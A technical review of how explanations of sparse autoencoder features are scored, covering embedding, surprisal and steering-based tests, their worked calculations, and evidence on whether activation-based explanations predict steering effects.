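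In principle, surprisal scoring can reward an explanation for naming a particular word, and Paulo and colleagues think it measures token specificity as well as relevance. I'm less sure how much specificity affects the score once the gains are summed across tokens. The gain on a token can't exceed its surprisal under the default explanation. If the model already gives "and" a 30% chance, a perfect prediction adds only ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. If an explanation about banking raises the probability of "overdraft" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it adds ln(100), or about 4.6. A passage about banking usually has several such words, although each helps the model predict the next, which leaves less for the explanation to add.

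The sum also covers every token in the passage, including those where the feature is zero. If an explanation makes "overdraft" easier to predict, its score rises by the same amount whether the feature is active on "overdraft" or on the full stop after it. Surprisal scoring therefore measures topical fit too, which may be why its rankings agree more closely with embedding scoring's than with any other test's.

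Surprisal scoring is also less convenient. A 70-billion-parameter model has to process each passage twice, although the default reading can be reused for every explanation of the same feature. The researcher also needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, as with the form of simulation that takes less compute. Paulo and colleagues think their set-up could be improved. To compare ways of writing explanations, they left out surprisal and used fuzzing, detection and embedding scoring, which were quick to compute and easy to interpret.

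### Passages in place of the explanation

An embedding score may be low because the explanation is poor or because the feature has no clear meaning to explain. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed the explanation from the test. Their method, example embedding scoring, tests whether the passages that activate a feature resemble each other more than they resemble other passages.

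Paulo and Belrose replace the explanation with an activating passage, the positive query. They compute its average similarity to a set of other activating passages and subtract its average similarity to a set of non-activating ones. If the query's similarities are 0.6 and 0.5 to two activating passages and 0.3 and 0.2 to two non-activating ones, the difference is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. They do the same in reverse for a non-activating query, then repeat the procedure with different queries and sets. The resulting AUROC is high when queries are reliably more similar to passages in their own group. All the activating passages in a set come from the same tenth of the activation range, so each tenth gets its own score.

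The 2025 experiments used features from SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, and the 22-million-parameter embedder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Passages from the highest tenth of a feature's activation range were the easiest to tell from non-activating text. Paulo and Belrose also tried to separate passages from different tenths of the same feature's range. The AUROCs were between 0.64 and 0.70 when one of the tenths was the highest, and close to 0.5 otherwise, even for tenths that were far apart.

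A value near 0.5 is not necessarily a failure in that comparison, because weak and strong passages should be indistinguishable if a feature means the same thing at every strength. But Paulo and Belrose suspect that the tenths differ mainly in their activating tokens, while the surrounding text stays much the same. They name low sensitivity to the activating token as the main weakness of the method. They marked those tokens, but there is no reason to expect an off-the-shelf embedding model to interpret the marks correctly.

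For the ICLR 2026 version of *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) fine-tuned the embedding model Stella on marked passages. They took about 300 features, all with fuzzing and detection scores above 0.7, from a network that they did not use in the evaluation. For each feature they built 100 sets, each with nine activating passages, nine non-activating passages and one query of each kind. The training moved each query's embedding closer to those of passages from its own group and further from those of the rest of the batch.

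Fine-tuning raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.42 to 0.78. It also moved the scores closer to fuzzing scores and further from detection scores, as one would expect if the model had learned to use the marks. Ordinary embedding models are therefore insensitive to which token activated the feature, but a modest amount of training can reduce this. Fine-tuning might also help the version with explanations, where a model could learn to match "the word 'plus'" to passages with "plus" marked.

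Example embedding scoring evaluates the feature, so it can't replace a test of the explanation. But the two could be used together. If a feature's passages cluster tightly but its explanation retrieves them poorly, the problem is more likely to be the explanation than the feature.

### Filtering and quick comparisons

In its 2024 post, EleutherAI imagined a process in which methods that need little compute map out the features and methods that need more follow up. Paulo and colleagues suggest two uses of that kind for embedding scoring: comparing drafts of explanations quickly, and separating broadly bad explanations from good ones so that someone can refine the bad ones. Paulo and Belrose suggest the fine-tuned example version for evaluating autoencoders on a large scale.

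When used as a filter, embedding scoring works best if low-scoring explanations get another test instead of being discarded. Discarding them would remove good explanations of words like "plus" along with the bad explanations, and those that remained would make the model's features look more topical than they are.

Comparing draft explanations of the same feature avoids some of this bias, but not all of it, because the feature and its passages stay fixed. When Paulo and colleagues wrote explanations from only the strongest activating passages, the median embedding score was 0.70, against 0.68 for explanations from the whole range of activation. Explanations from the whole range scored higher on fuzzing (0.77 against 0.73) and detection (0.74 against 0.72). The differences are small, but someone who relied on embedding scores alone would have chosen to use only the strongest passages.

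The choice of non-activating passages matters even more in embedding scoring than in detection. Because delphi picks its hard negatives by embedding similarity, using them here would remove most of the difference that the test relies on and could push even a correct explanation's score towards 0.5.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use embedding scores in a visual tool for finding faulty explanations. They took 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B, each with three explanations from different language models, and scored every explanation by fuzzing, detection and embedding. The tool averages the scores and flags a feature for revision if the average falls below a cut-off, 0.35 by default. Experts then inspect a selection of the remaining features, and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest.

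Kim and colleagues also tested the default cut-offs without the experts, comparing the results with labels that one of the researchers had settled on for 233 features with help from a language model. The cut-offs correctly classified 84% of the well-explained features, but they also put 58% of the noisy features, whose activating passages have no coherent pattern, in the well-explained category. The cut-offs correctly identified only 10% of the noisy features, while the three experts identified between 67% and 87%.

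This is a harsh test of the scores. The tool had picked out many of the 233 features because they were ambiguous, and a cut-off of 0.35 is lenient when guessing would give 0.5 on each test. The average also mixes three tests, so the errors can't be attributed to embedding scoring. Still, the experts could see all the scores, and two largely disregarded them. The third consulted them to confirm judgements but never changed one as a result.

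## How is an explanation tested by steering on the feature?

Detection, fuzzing, embedding and surprisal scoring all grade an explanation by how well it predicts which text activates a feature. But some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found that feature 157 in a 131,000-feature autoencoder for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B causes the model to produce words associated with reputation. It is active where such a word is likely to come next, which could be after "the scandal damaged the bank's" or "the hotel has long enjoyed a". These phrases have little in common except what tends to follow them. The feature's detection score was only 0.6.

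An explainer describing this feature by its input would have to work out what makes a reputation word likely, which is roughly what the model's earlier layers compute. Paulo and colleagues expect that to be hard when the model is very capable, even if the feature's effect on the output stays simple. They call a feature whose effect is easy to explain an output feature.

They also want causal evidence, because a feature can be active on text about reputation without making the model write about reputation. Anyone who plans to steer a model needs to know what steering will do.

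### The intervention score

In intervention scoring, the model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature changed. A scorer reads each text, and the researchers record how probable it finds the explanation. The score is the average rise in log probability:

S = average over prompts of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | clean text)]

Here z is the explanation and p is the scorer's probability. For each prompt, Paulo and colleagues sample one steered and one clean text at a temperature of 1, the model's ordinary level of randomness.

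The scorer is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, chosen because base models give better calibrated probabilities. Its prompt lists passages, each followed by a sentence saying that the passage "contains an amplified amount of" some concept. For a line about oranges being someone's favourite food, the concept is "fruits and vegetables". The explanation goes in the same slot after the passage under test.

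The example below uses invented texts and probabilities for the explanation "reputation". The units are nats, the units of natural logarithms.

| Prompt | Clean text | Steered text | log p after clean | log p after steered | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scandal damaged the bank's | share price for several years | reputation and its good name | −9.0 | −3.5 | 5.5 |
| The hotel has long enjoyed a | reputation for good food | reputation as a respected hotel | −4.0 | −3.4 | 0.6 |
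| She is known as a | careful and patient teacher | highly regarded and trusted surgeon | −7.9 | −5.6 | 2.3 |

The average rise is 8.4 / 3 = 2.8 nats, so steering makes the explanation e^2.8 ≈ 16 times as probable on a typical prompt.

The clean text serves as a baseline, like the default explanation in surprisal scoring. Subtracting its value also removes whatever the model would have written anyway. In the hotel example, the clean text already mentions a reputation, so the correct explanation gains almost nothing. This is probably common with output features, because the prompts come from places where the feature is active.

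The score's maximum depends on how probable the explanation is to begin with, as it does for tokens in surprisal scoring. An explanation that starts at a probability of 1 in 20 can gain at most 3.0 nats, while one that starts at 1 in 10,000 can gain up to 9.2. A rise of 2.8 nats would be nearly perfect for a common word but modest for a rare one. The score is therefore better suited to comparing averages over many features than to grading a single explanation.

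The format also favours explanations that fit naturally after "an amplified amount of". "Reputation" does, but "ends the sentence early" and descriptions of what the feature suppresses don't.

### Why the strength has to be fixed

If the steering is strong enough, the model produces nearly the same tokens for any prompt. An explanation that names those tokens will then score well, even if the feature is just a random direction with no meaning. Steering each feature by the same amount doesn't solve this, because an amount that barely changes the output for one feature may severely disrupt it for another.

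Paulo and colleagues instead define strength by its effect on the model's predictions. They use the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p(t) is the clean model's probability for next token t, and q(t) is the steered model's, then

KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

and the strength is the average of this over prompts. Suppose the clean model gives "reputation" a probability of 0.1, and steering raises it to 0.5 while shrinking every other token's probability in proportion. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.37 nats. Raising the probability to 0.9 gives 1.76 nats, and raising it to 0.99 gives 3.82. The number keeps growing as the model's ordinary choices become impossible.

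Comparing features at the same divergence means comparing them at the same amount of disturbance. The texts may still differ in readability, because the calculation above would give the same divergence if the favoured token were a stray bracket.

### Prompts, tuning and controls

Paulo and colleagues leave out features active on fewer than 200 tokens of their web text. For each remaining feature, they collect 40 activating passages of 64 tokens, eight from each fifth of the activation range. They give ten passages to the explainer and use the other 30 for scoring. They cut each passage just after the first token that activates the feature, so the feature is zero on every token of the prompt except the last.

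The model then writes up to eight tokens. In the steered run, the researchers add to the feature at the last prompt token and at every position after it. They choose the amount by binary search, measuring the divergence on the scoring prompts at each step and stopping when it is within 10% of the target. Divergence doesn't always rise steadily with the amount added, so the search sometimes misses the target.

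The explainer, also Llama 3.1 8B, receives its ten prompts along with the tokens whose probabilities rose most, and summarises what the feature promotes. It does not receive the steered texts. The explanation is therefore based on immediate effects on the next token, while the score tests it against steered text that the model writes from other prompts.

One control applies the same process to an autoencoder with 131,072 random directions, about 50 of them active on each token. If steering on any direction produced explainable text, these random features would also score well. A second control shuffles the explanations among features in the same layer and at the same strength. If the explanations were vague enough to fit any steered text, the shuffled ones would score as well as the originals.

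Trained features with their own explanations scored higher than either control, and their advantage over random features was clearest under stronger steering. Scores were small in early layers and higher in later ones. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to later features being closer to the model's output. Random features remained unexplainable even in late layers, so being near the output isn't enough by itself to make a feature explainable.

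A low score in an early layer is harder to interpret. The feature may have no describable effect, or its effect may pass through so many later layers that eight tokens aren't enough to reveal it.

### Counting how often the concept appears

Puri and colleagues include a steering test in FADE, alongside the clarity, responsiveness and purity measures. Their faithfulness score is based on how often the concept in the explanation appears in steered text. They take 50 random passages and have the model continue each for 30 tokens, with the feature set to different multiples of the highest activation they observed for it: −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. A language model rates the continuations for the concept. Then

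faithfulness = max(max(R) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R lists the share of continuations with the concept at each setting, and R₀ is the share when the feature is zero. Here is an invented case:

| Multiple of highest activation | −50 | −10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations with the concept, out of 50 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 9 |

The best setting gives 14 out of 50, or 0.28, and the baseline is 0.04. Faithfulness is therefore (0.28 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.25. Steering closes a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a model that always produces the concept.

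This score is easier to read than a rise in nats, since 0 means no increase and 1 means that every continuation has the concept. But taking the best of several settings can inflate the score by chance. If a concept had a 4% chance of appearing in each continuation at every setting, the best of the six non-zero settings would usually beat the baseline, and the expected score would be about 0.04 instead of 0. The formula also gives no credit when a feature suppresses a concept, which Puri and colleagues acknowledge.

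The larger problem is that Puri and colleagues, to save computation, run the steering test only on features whose clarity and responsiveness both reach 0.5. Both scores depend on the feature's activations, so an explanation that correctly described the reputation feature's effect could score too low to be tested, even though features of this kind are the main reason for testing by steering.

### Choosing between three sets of texts

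In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) turn the test into a multiple-choice question. They generate three sets of texts by steering the model on the feature and, separately, on two other features picked at random. GPT-4o mini reads the explanation and all three sets, then chooses the set that matches the explanation. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

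Each set has 12 texts of up to 25 tokens, generated from three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths each. The strengths are set to reach two target divergences, 0.25 and 0.5, once with a positive activation and once with a negative one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure divergence on the next token only and average it over the prompts. They built the test to compare explanations written from a feature's effects with explanations written from its activations. The explanations written from activations generally did worse.

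The judge's answer for each feature is either right or wrong, so accuracy is useful only as an average over many features, adjusted for guessing. If the judge recognises the right set for a share s of the features and guesses among the three sets for the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/3. An accuracy of 50% then means that it recognised the right set for only 25% of the features.

Alternatives drawn from random features are easy to rule out, as random passages are in detection, so a vague explanation can still score well. Drawing them from features with similar effects would make the test harder.

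### Scoring changes in the next token

In *From Input to Output* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues describe an agent, a language model that chooses its own experiments, which explains both what activates a feature and what effect the feature has. To grade the account of the effect, they steer in contexts where the feature is already active, by default at the token where it is strongest. They then record how steering changes the logits, the raw scores that the steered model turns into next-token probabilities, without using any generated text.

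A judge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) looks at the 30 tokens whose logits rose most and the 30 whose logits fell most, and marks those that fit the explanation. Coverage is the share of the total rise that belongs to marked tokens. The penalty is the total fall in the logits of marked tokens, divided by the total rise. The output score is coverage minus penalty, and an explanation passes if it scores at least 0.5.

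With a shorter, invented list, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Change in logit | Fits "words about reputation"? | Fits "nouns"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| reputation | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| prestige | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| credibility | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| kitchen | +1 | No | Yes |
| honour | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| rain | −2 | No | Yes |

The rises add up to 8. "Words about reputation" has a coverage of 7/8 and a penalty of 1/8, so it scores 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. "Nouns" covers every token that rose, but it also covers both tokens that fell, so it scores 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. An earlier version of the score counted only the ten tokens that rose most, and Liu and colleagues found that broad explanations could easily score too high on it. The penalty helps, but "nouns" would still pass.

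The agent uses this score to improve its explanations. It has up to ten rounds in which to revise the wording or change the prompts and steering strength. The mean score over 250 features rose from 0.33 to 0.70, but some of that rise may come from finding prompts and strengths that suit the explanation. Scoring the final explanations on fresh prompts, at a strength the agent couldn't change, would show how much of the rise remains.

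Arad, Mueller and Belinkov use "output score" for a different measure in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). They start with the tokens that the feature's direction points to most strongly in the model's vocabulary. They then steer on the feature with a factor of 10, using the prompt "In my experience," and find which of those tokens ranks highest in the model's output. The score is that token's probability multiplied by 1 − r/|V|, where r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The calculation doesn't use a written explanation, so a high score identifies a feature that is good for steering but doesn't show that an explanation of it is correct.

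### Four choices that change the result

| | Strength | Prompts | What the judge does | Incoherent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Tuned to a target divergence | 30 passages, cut where the feature first activates | Llama 3.1 8B gives the explanation a probability | Limited by the target, not excluded |
| Puri and colleagues | Fixed multiples of the highest activation, best one kept | 50 random passages | A language model rates each text for the concept | Not checked |
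| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Tuned to divergences of 0.25 and 0.5 | Three open-ended openings | GPT-4o mini picks one of three sets | Limited by the targets, not excluded |
| Liu and colleagues | Adjusted per feature, up to a cap | Up to five contexts where the feature is active | DeepSeek-V4-Pro marks tokens that fit | No text generated |

The choice of steering strength depends on the goal. To learn what a feature can do, it makes sense to try many strengths and keep the best. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does this with five standard strengths, plus four higher ones for features that have no effect at the first five. But to compare explanations across features, researchers need to disturb the model equally for each feature. Otherwise, the features that tolerate the strongest steering will seem to have the best explanations.

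The choice of prompt matters because a feature's effect can depend on the context. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition, and promotes the concept of war. Steering on it might produce "trade war" or "bidding war" in a business passage, but text about armies after "I think". Paulo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues start from contexts that activate the feature, which tests what it does where it normally operates. Neutral openings test whether the effect appears without help from the context, which is closer to what someone steering a chatbot would want to know.

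The available checks on the judges are mostly reassuring. Three graduate students did the multiple-choice task of Gur-Arieh and colleagues for 100 features, and a statistical test supported using GPT-4o mini in their place. When Liu and colleagues repeated their scoring with GPT-5.6-Sol, it agreed with the original judge on 87% of pass-or-fail decisions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compares a judge's labels for 191 generations with a person's. The person agreed on 90% of the texts in which the judge reported an effect, and the judge found 98% of the texts in which the person had marked one. This shows that the judge can read steered text accurately, but steering on many other features might produce the same effect.

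Incoherent text is the hardest of the four to settle. Output like "reputation reputation reputation" is evidence about the feature, but it is no longer normal language model output. Puri and colleagues don't check whether their steered texts are grammatical or coherent, and two of their steering strengths are 10 and 50 times the highest natural activation. In separate steering runs on the same model and layer (Gemma 2 2B, layer 20), Liu and colleagues found that repetition dominated the text at factors of 3 and above. The scales may not match exactly, but many of the high-strength texts in FADE are probably badly degraded, and a repeated keyword would still count as expressing the concept.

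Matching the divergence reduces the damage if the target is low enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features and got similar scores but more degenerate text, so they kept their lower pair of targets. They told the judge to consider the content of the texts and not their quality, so garbled text with the right keywords can still win. A ceiling on divergence also doesn't show which steering runs worked. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), where the aim was to steer a model towards a particular answer, all seven successes had a divergence below 12, but so did 12 runs that didn't count as successes.

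Another option is to grade coherence separately and combine the grades. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, rates text from 0 to 2 on each of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). *Beyond Token Scale* penalizes incoherence less. Its score is 0.7C + 0.3C × H/100, where C is the concept score and H is the coherence score out of 100, so text with full marks for the concept and none for coherence still gets 70% of the maximum. *Many Are My Names* puts degenerate text in a separate category, so it doesn't have to choose a weight.

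How much fluency affects the score depends on the layer. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) steers on autoencoder features and on groups of neurons at seven target divergences, in both directions, with eight texts for each combination. GPT-4o mini rates the 112 texts for concept and fluency. Early layers scored relatively high on concept alone but lower once fluency was included, because changes there spread through the rest of the network and often damage the writing. A test that ignored fluency would make early features look much better for steering than they are.

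## Do explanations that predict activation also predict the effect of steering?

Explanations written from activating passages usually predict steered text only a little better than chance, and raising their scores on activation tests does little to improve these predictions. One result that later papers cite on this question comes from an experiment that made a different comparison.

### A correlation between two sets of explanations

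Paulo and colleagues gave each feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B two explanations. They based one on passages that activated the feature and graded it by fuzzing. They based the other on the tokens that steering made more probable and graded it by intervention scoring. Across features, the fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation.

This finding shows that some features, like the one that promotes words about reputation, are easier to describe by their output than by their input. It doesn't show that activation-based explanations fail under steering, because the experiment never tested those explanations by steering. Suppose "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0.95 in fuzzing, while an output-based explanation of the same feature, "San Francisco", gains only 1 nat under intervention. For a second feature, suppose the corresponding scores are 0.6 and 2.8 nats. The correlation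 across these two features is negative, but "Golden Gate Bridge" could still describe the first feature's steered text perfectly.

The pattern also doesn't hold in every layer. Intervention scores in early layers are too small to show much correlation. Layer 41, the model's last, also shows little correlation, and Paulo and colleagues don't know why.

Later papers have concluded more from the result than it supports. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov cite it as evidence that activation-based explanations have a weak negative correlation with the causal role of features. Supporting that claim would require scoring the same explanation on how well it predicts activation and how well it predicts the effect of steering.

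### An early test on neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found them mediocre even at predicting activation. For 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50.

The causal test copied activations from one prompt to another. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a group of neurons encodes the year, copying that group's activations from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer 2001. The actual tasks involved comparing numbers, converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities. For each task, the researchers picked the neurons in a layer whose explanations matched the concept with the highest scores.

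Copying those neurons changed the answer about as often as copying the same number of random ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers did somewhat better than random. But copying worked far better on every task when the researchers picked neurons by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, copying the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect of copying the whole layer.

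That last comparison shows that the explanations failed because they picked out the wrong neurons. The layer did carry the concept, and copying activations was enough to change the answer. The copied values came from real prompts, so there was no steering strength to get wrong. However, the result applies to groups of hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron changed the model's answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about what one autoencoder feature can do.

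### One explanation, two tests

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each explanation on activation and steering. In the activation test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the explanation and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The explanation passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on average than the other five. The steering test is the choice among three sets of texts, where guessing is right 33% of the time.

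One study compared explanations based on activating passages, on the feature's effect on output tokens, and on both together. For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (the running total to which each layer adds its output), activation-based explanations passed the steering test 49% of the time, while two kinds of output-based explanation passed 55% and 57%.

Three other groups of autoencoders gave weaker results. In the table, "MLP" marks features from the output of a layer's feed-forward block, and the output-based explanations were written from the tokens that steering promoted. The margins of error are two to three percentage points.

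| Features | Evidence for the explanation | Passed activation test | Passed steering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | Activating passages | 56% | 50% |
| | Output tokens | 25% | 53% |
| | Both | 66% | 49% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Activating passages | 44% | 44% |
| | Output tokens | 25% | 43% |
| | Both | 59% | 47% |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | Activating passages | 40% | 34% |
| | Output tokens | 6% | 37% |
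| | Both | 51% | 40% |

The activation test clearly separates the first two kinds of explanation in every group, but the steering test barely separates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their steering test fairly noisy, but noise can't explain why the scores are so low. Adjusted for guessing, a score of 49% on Gemma means the judge recognised the right texts for about 24% of features. With output-based explanations, it recognised them for 32% to 35%. Switching to these explanations therefore helped with roughly one feature in ten, and about two-thirds of features failed with both kinds.

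For the MLP features of GPT-2, activation-based explanations did no better than guessing on the steering test. Output-based explanations did only slightly better, so the poor result may not be due to the activation-based explanations themselves.

Explanations written from both kinds of evidence scored highest on both tests for Gemma, by 6 to 10 percentage points. But for the Llama MLP features, adding the output tokens helped only on the activation test.

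### Better activation scores, same faithfulness

Puri and colleagues also found that changes to the explainer can improve clarity, which depends on activations, without improving faithfulness, which depends on steering. Average faithfulness was 0.10 with Llama 3.2 1B as the explainer and 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B. Switching to GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.50 to 0.61 but left faithfulness at 0.17. Giving the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity by a similar amount, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16.

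Very bad explanations predict steering worse, but past a modest level of quality, predicting activation better seems to make no difference. Describing features by the vocabulary tokens that each feature's direction points to did help, raising faithfulness to 0.29 from 0.21 for the paper's usual activation-based explanations, but clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38. The averages may not all cover the same features, because explanations with low activation scores are never tested on steering.

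The gap between types of feature was much larger. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, explanations of neurons scored about as well on activation measures as those of autoencoder features (0.74 against 0.78 for responsiveness), but they scored lower on faithfulness (0.01 against 0.16). Neuron explanations scored below 0.03 on faithfulness in all four layers tested.

Some of the neurons may have failed because the steering was too weak, so the results don't establish that neurons detect concepts without causing the model to express them. Puri and colleagues used multiples of the highest observed activation for autoencoder features, but for neurons they multiplied whatever activation the neuron already had. On a random passage, a neuron with an activation of 0.01 would rise only to 0.5 at the strongest setting, even if it reaches 5 on text that contains its concept.

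### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish output features from input features, which mainly respond to what the model has just read. They score each feature using a list of 20 tokens that its direction points to. The output score is high if steering makes a token on the list probable, and the input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on the list.

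They scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, this was reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

Two features from the 2B model show the difference. One, in layer 8, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Moderate steering had no obvious effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly. Another, in layer 22, is associated with "hair" but has an input score of zero. Steering it at the right strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

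Steering with the "primary" feature makes the model write as if the previous word had been "primary". An explanation such as "the word 'primary'" is correct, and a reader who thinks about which word comes next can use it to predict the effect. But a judge that looks for "primary" in the text would mark the explanation wrong.

This also explains why the two scores are seldom both high. For that to happen, a feature must respond to a word and then promote the same word or others on its list. Language rarely repeats a word immediately, so there is little reason to expect many such features. One exception is a feature for "contact" that makes the model write "lenses". A low input score therefore means that the feature responds to one set of words and promotes another, not that its input is hard to describe.

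Liu and colleagues studied that relationship directly, using written explanations of each feature's input and output. Their agent found passing explanations of both for 215 of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B. For 29% of the 215, the two explanations had the same core meaning. For example, one feature responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".

For 64%, the meanings were different but connected. A feature that responds to tourism promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai, and one that responds to eligibility for a programme promotes "apply" and "file". For the remaining 7%, the researchers could find no connection. One such feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". A language model helped classify the pairs and the researchers reviewed them, but the line between "same" and "connected" is a matter of judgement.

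Whether the activation-based explanation "fails" for the middle group depends on the test. Given three sets of texts, a judge would probably match "tourism" to the set about Malibu and Kauai. But a judge asked to mark each promoted token that fits "words about tourism" might reject most of the place names. Such differences between tests must explain part of the disagreement between studies.

Activation is also a poor guide for choosing which features to steer on. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour gives suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov suggest using the output score instead. When they removed features that scored below 0.01, about 60% of the total, the average number of target tokens in each steered text rose from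 0.5–0.6 to about 1. This check is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

Their test on AxBench is more independent, because it uses separately written concept labels. They report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores. Their own run without a filter scored 0.29 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.39 in layer 31, and the strictest filter raised these scores to 0.55 and 0.47.

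On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the filter may not help at all. Liu and colleagues compared ways of selecting features for 500 AxBench concepts, averaging each method's scores over different numbers of features kept. Their agent's selection scored 23% higher than no selection and 31% higher than the output-score filter, which implies that the filter did about 6% worse than no selection.

### The same label at different strengths

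A common way to check an explanation is to steer on the feature at one strength and see whether the expected text appears. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that one strength isn't enough. They steered on features of small chat models over a range of strengths, including negative ones, which suppress the feature.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B is most active where the model says it has no personal thoughts or feelings, so its label is "AI self-disclaimer". Suppressing it should remove these disclaimers, and amplifying it should keep or increase them. The first row of the table gives the share of answers with a disclaimer when the researchers asked the model about its own nature. The second row is for a feature with a steadier response, and gives the share of answers that use words like "consciousness" and "meaning". A strength of 500 is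 about a third of the typical size of activations at that layer.

| Feature | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI self-disclaimer" | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| "Humans creating art" | 0% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 92% |

At a steering strength of 500, the model produced contemplative text about "the nature of thought" instead of disclaimers. This suggests that the label describes what the feature does near its usual activation, but not at higher strengths.

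But much of that text was repetitive. At strength 500, 84 of 96 answers repeated phrases, compared with 7 of 96 without steering, and the usual checks for repeated words and very short answers did not detect this. The response of a third feature, "metaphysical questions", also appeared to reverse at high strength, until the researchers found that 89% of the outputs were loops or nonsense.

They found a cleaner case in Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing another disclaimer feature cut the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed as varied as before. The label correctly predicts the fall in disclaimers but not the switch to "we".

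Nobody knows how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 Qwen features most closely tied to the model's introspective style and found no other coherent switch. However, steering strong enough to change the style usually also damaged the text, so the screen could easily have missed some.

### How often steering produces the labelled concept

The lowest success rates come from Pythia-70M, a small model. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained two autoencoders on it, one with a penalty on large weights. They sampled 300 features from each autoencoder, had a language model explain them, and used three prompts to test steering on every feature that received a valid explanation. GPT-5.1 compared the steered and unsteered texts on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no difference in how they related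 to the concept. Scores of 4 or 5 counted as successes.

Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) with the ordinary autoencoder and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with the penalised one. The penalty eliminated about 90% of the features, and only 185 of the 300 sampled from the remainder received a valid explanation, so the 13.0% rate is for a more select group of features.

They also checked whether features with better activation-based explanations were easier to steer with. The Spearman correlation was 0.060 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.144 for the penalised one. They treat the second as a real but modest link, with a p-value of 0.0007. That p-value fits a sample of 555, which counts the three attempts on each of the 185 features as independent. With a sample of 185, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.05. Even if the link is real, it is so weak that a feature's activation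 score is almost no help in predicting how easy that feature is to steer with.

These rates probably understate what the features can do, because every feature was steered at the same strength and a 70-million-parameter model writes poor text even without steering. The experiment also had no comparison with random directions, so the share of successes due to chance is unknown.

### Why an explanation fails under steering

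A failure can mean that the explanation is wrong, that the feature detects something without driving it, that the steering strength was badly chosen, or that the judge missed a small change. A success rate alone can't distinguish these causes, but some of the experiments can.

To test the explanation, researchers can keep the steered texts the same and change only the explanation, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. If an output-based explanation passes where the activation-based one failed, the feature clearly has an effect that the first explanation did not describe. Their Gemma results suggest that this accounts for a minority of failures. The share may be higher than one in ten, because output-based explanations can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues found that, on 100 features, explanations from the same token-change method averaged 28% on their output score, while those refined by their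 agent averaged 67%. Better wording may not account for all of that gain.

It is harder to show that a feature only detects. That would require finding no describable effect at any reasonable strength, in any context. Other features can also hide an effect, so testing a feature alone can make it look less important than it is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen that they could suppress one at a time without harming the model's recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 outputs kept their layout but filled it with placeholders, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". None of 360 outputs did this when they suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for size.

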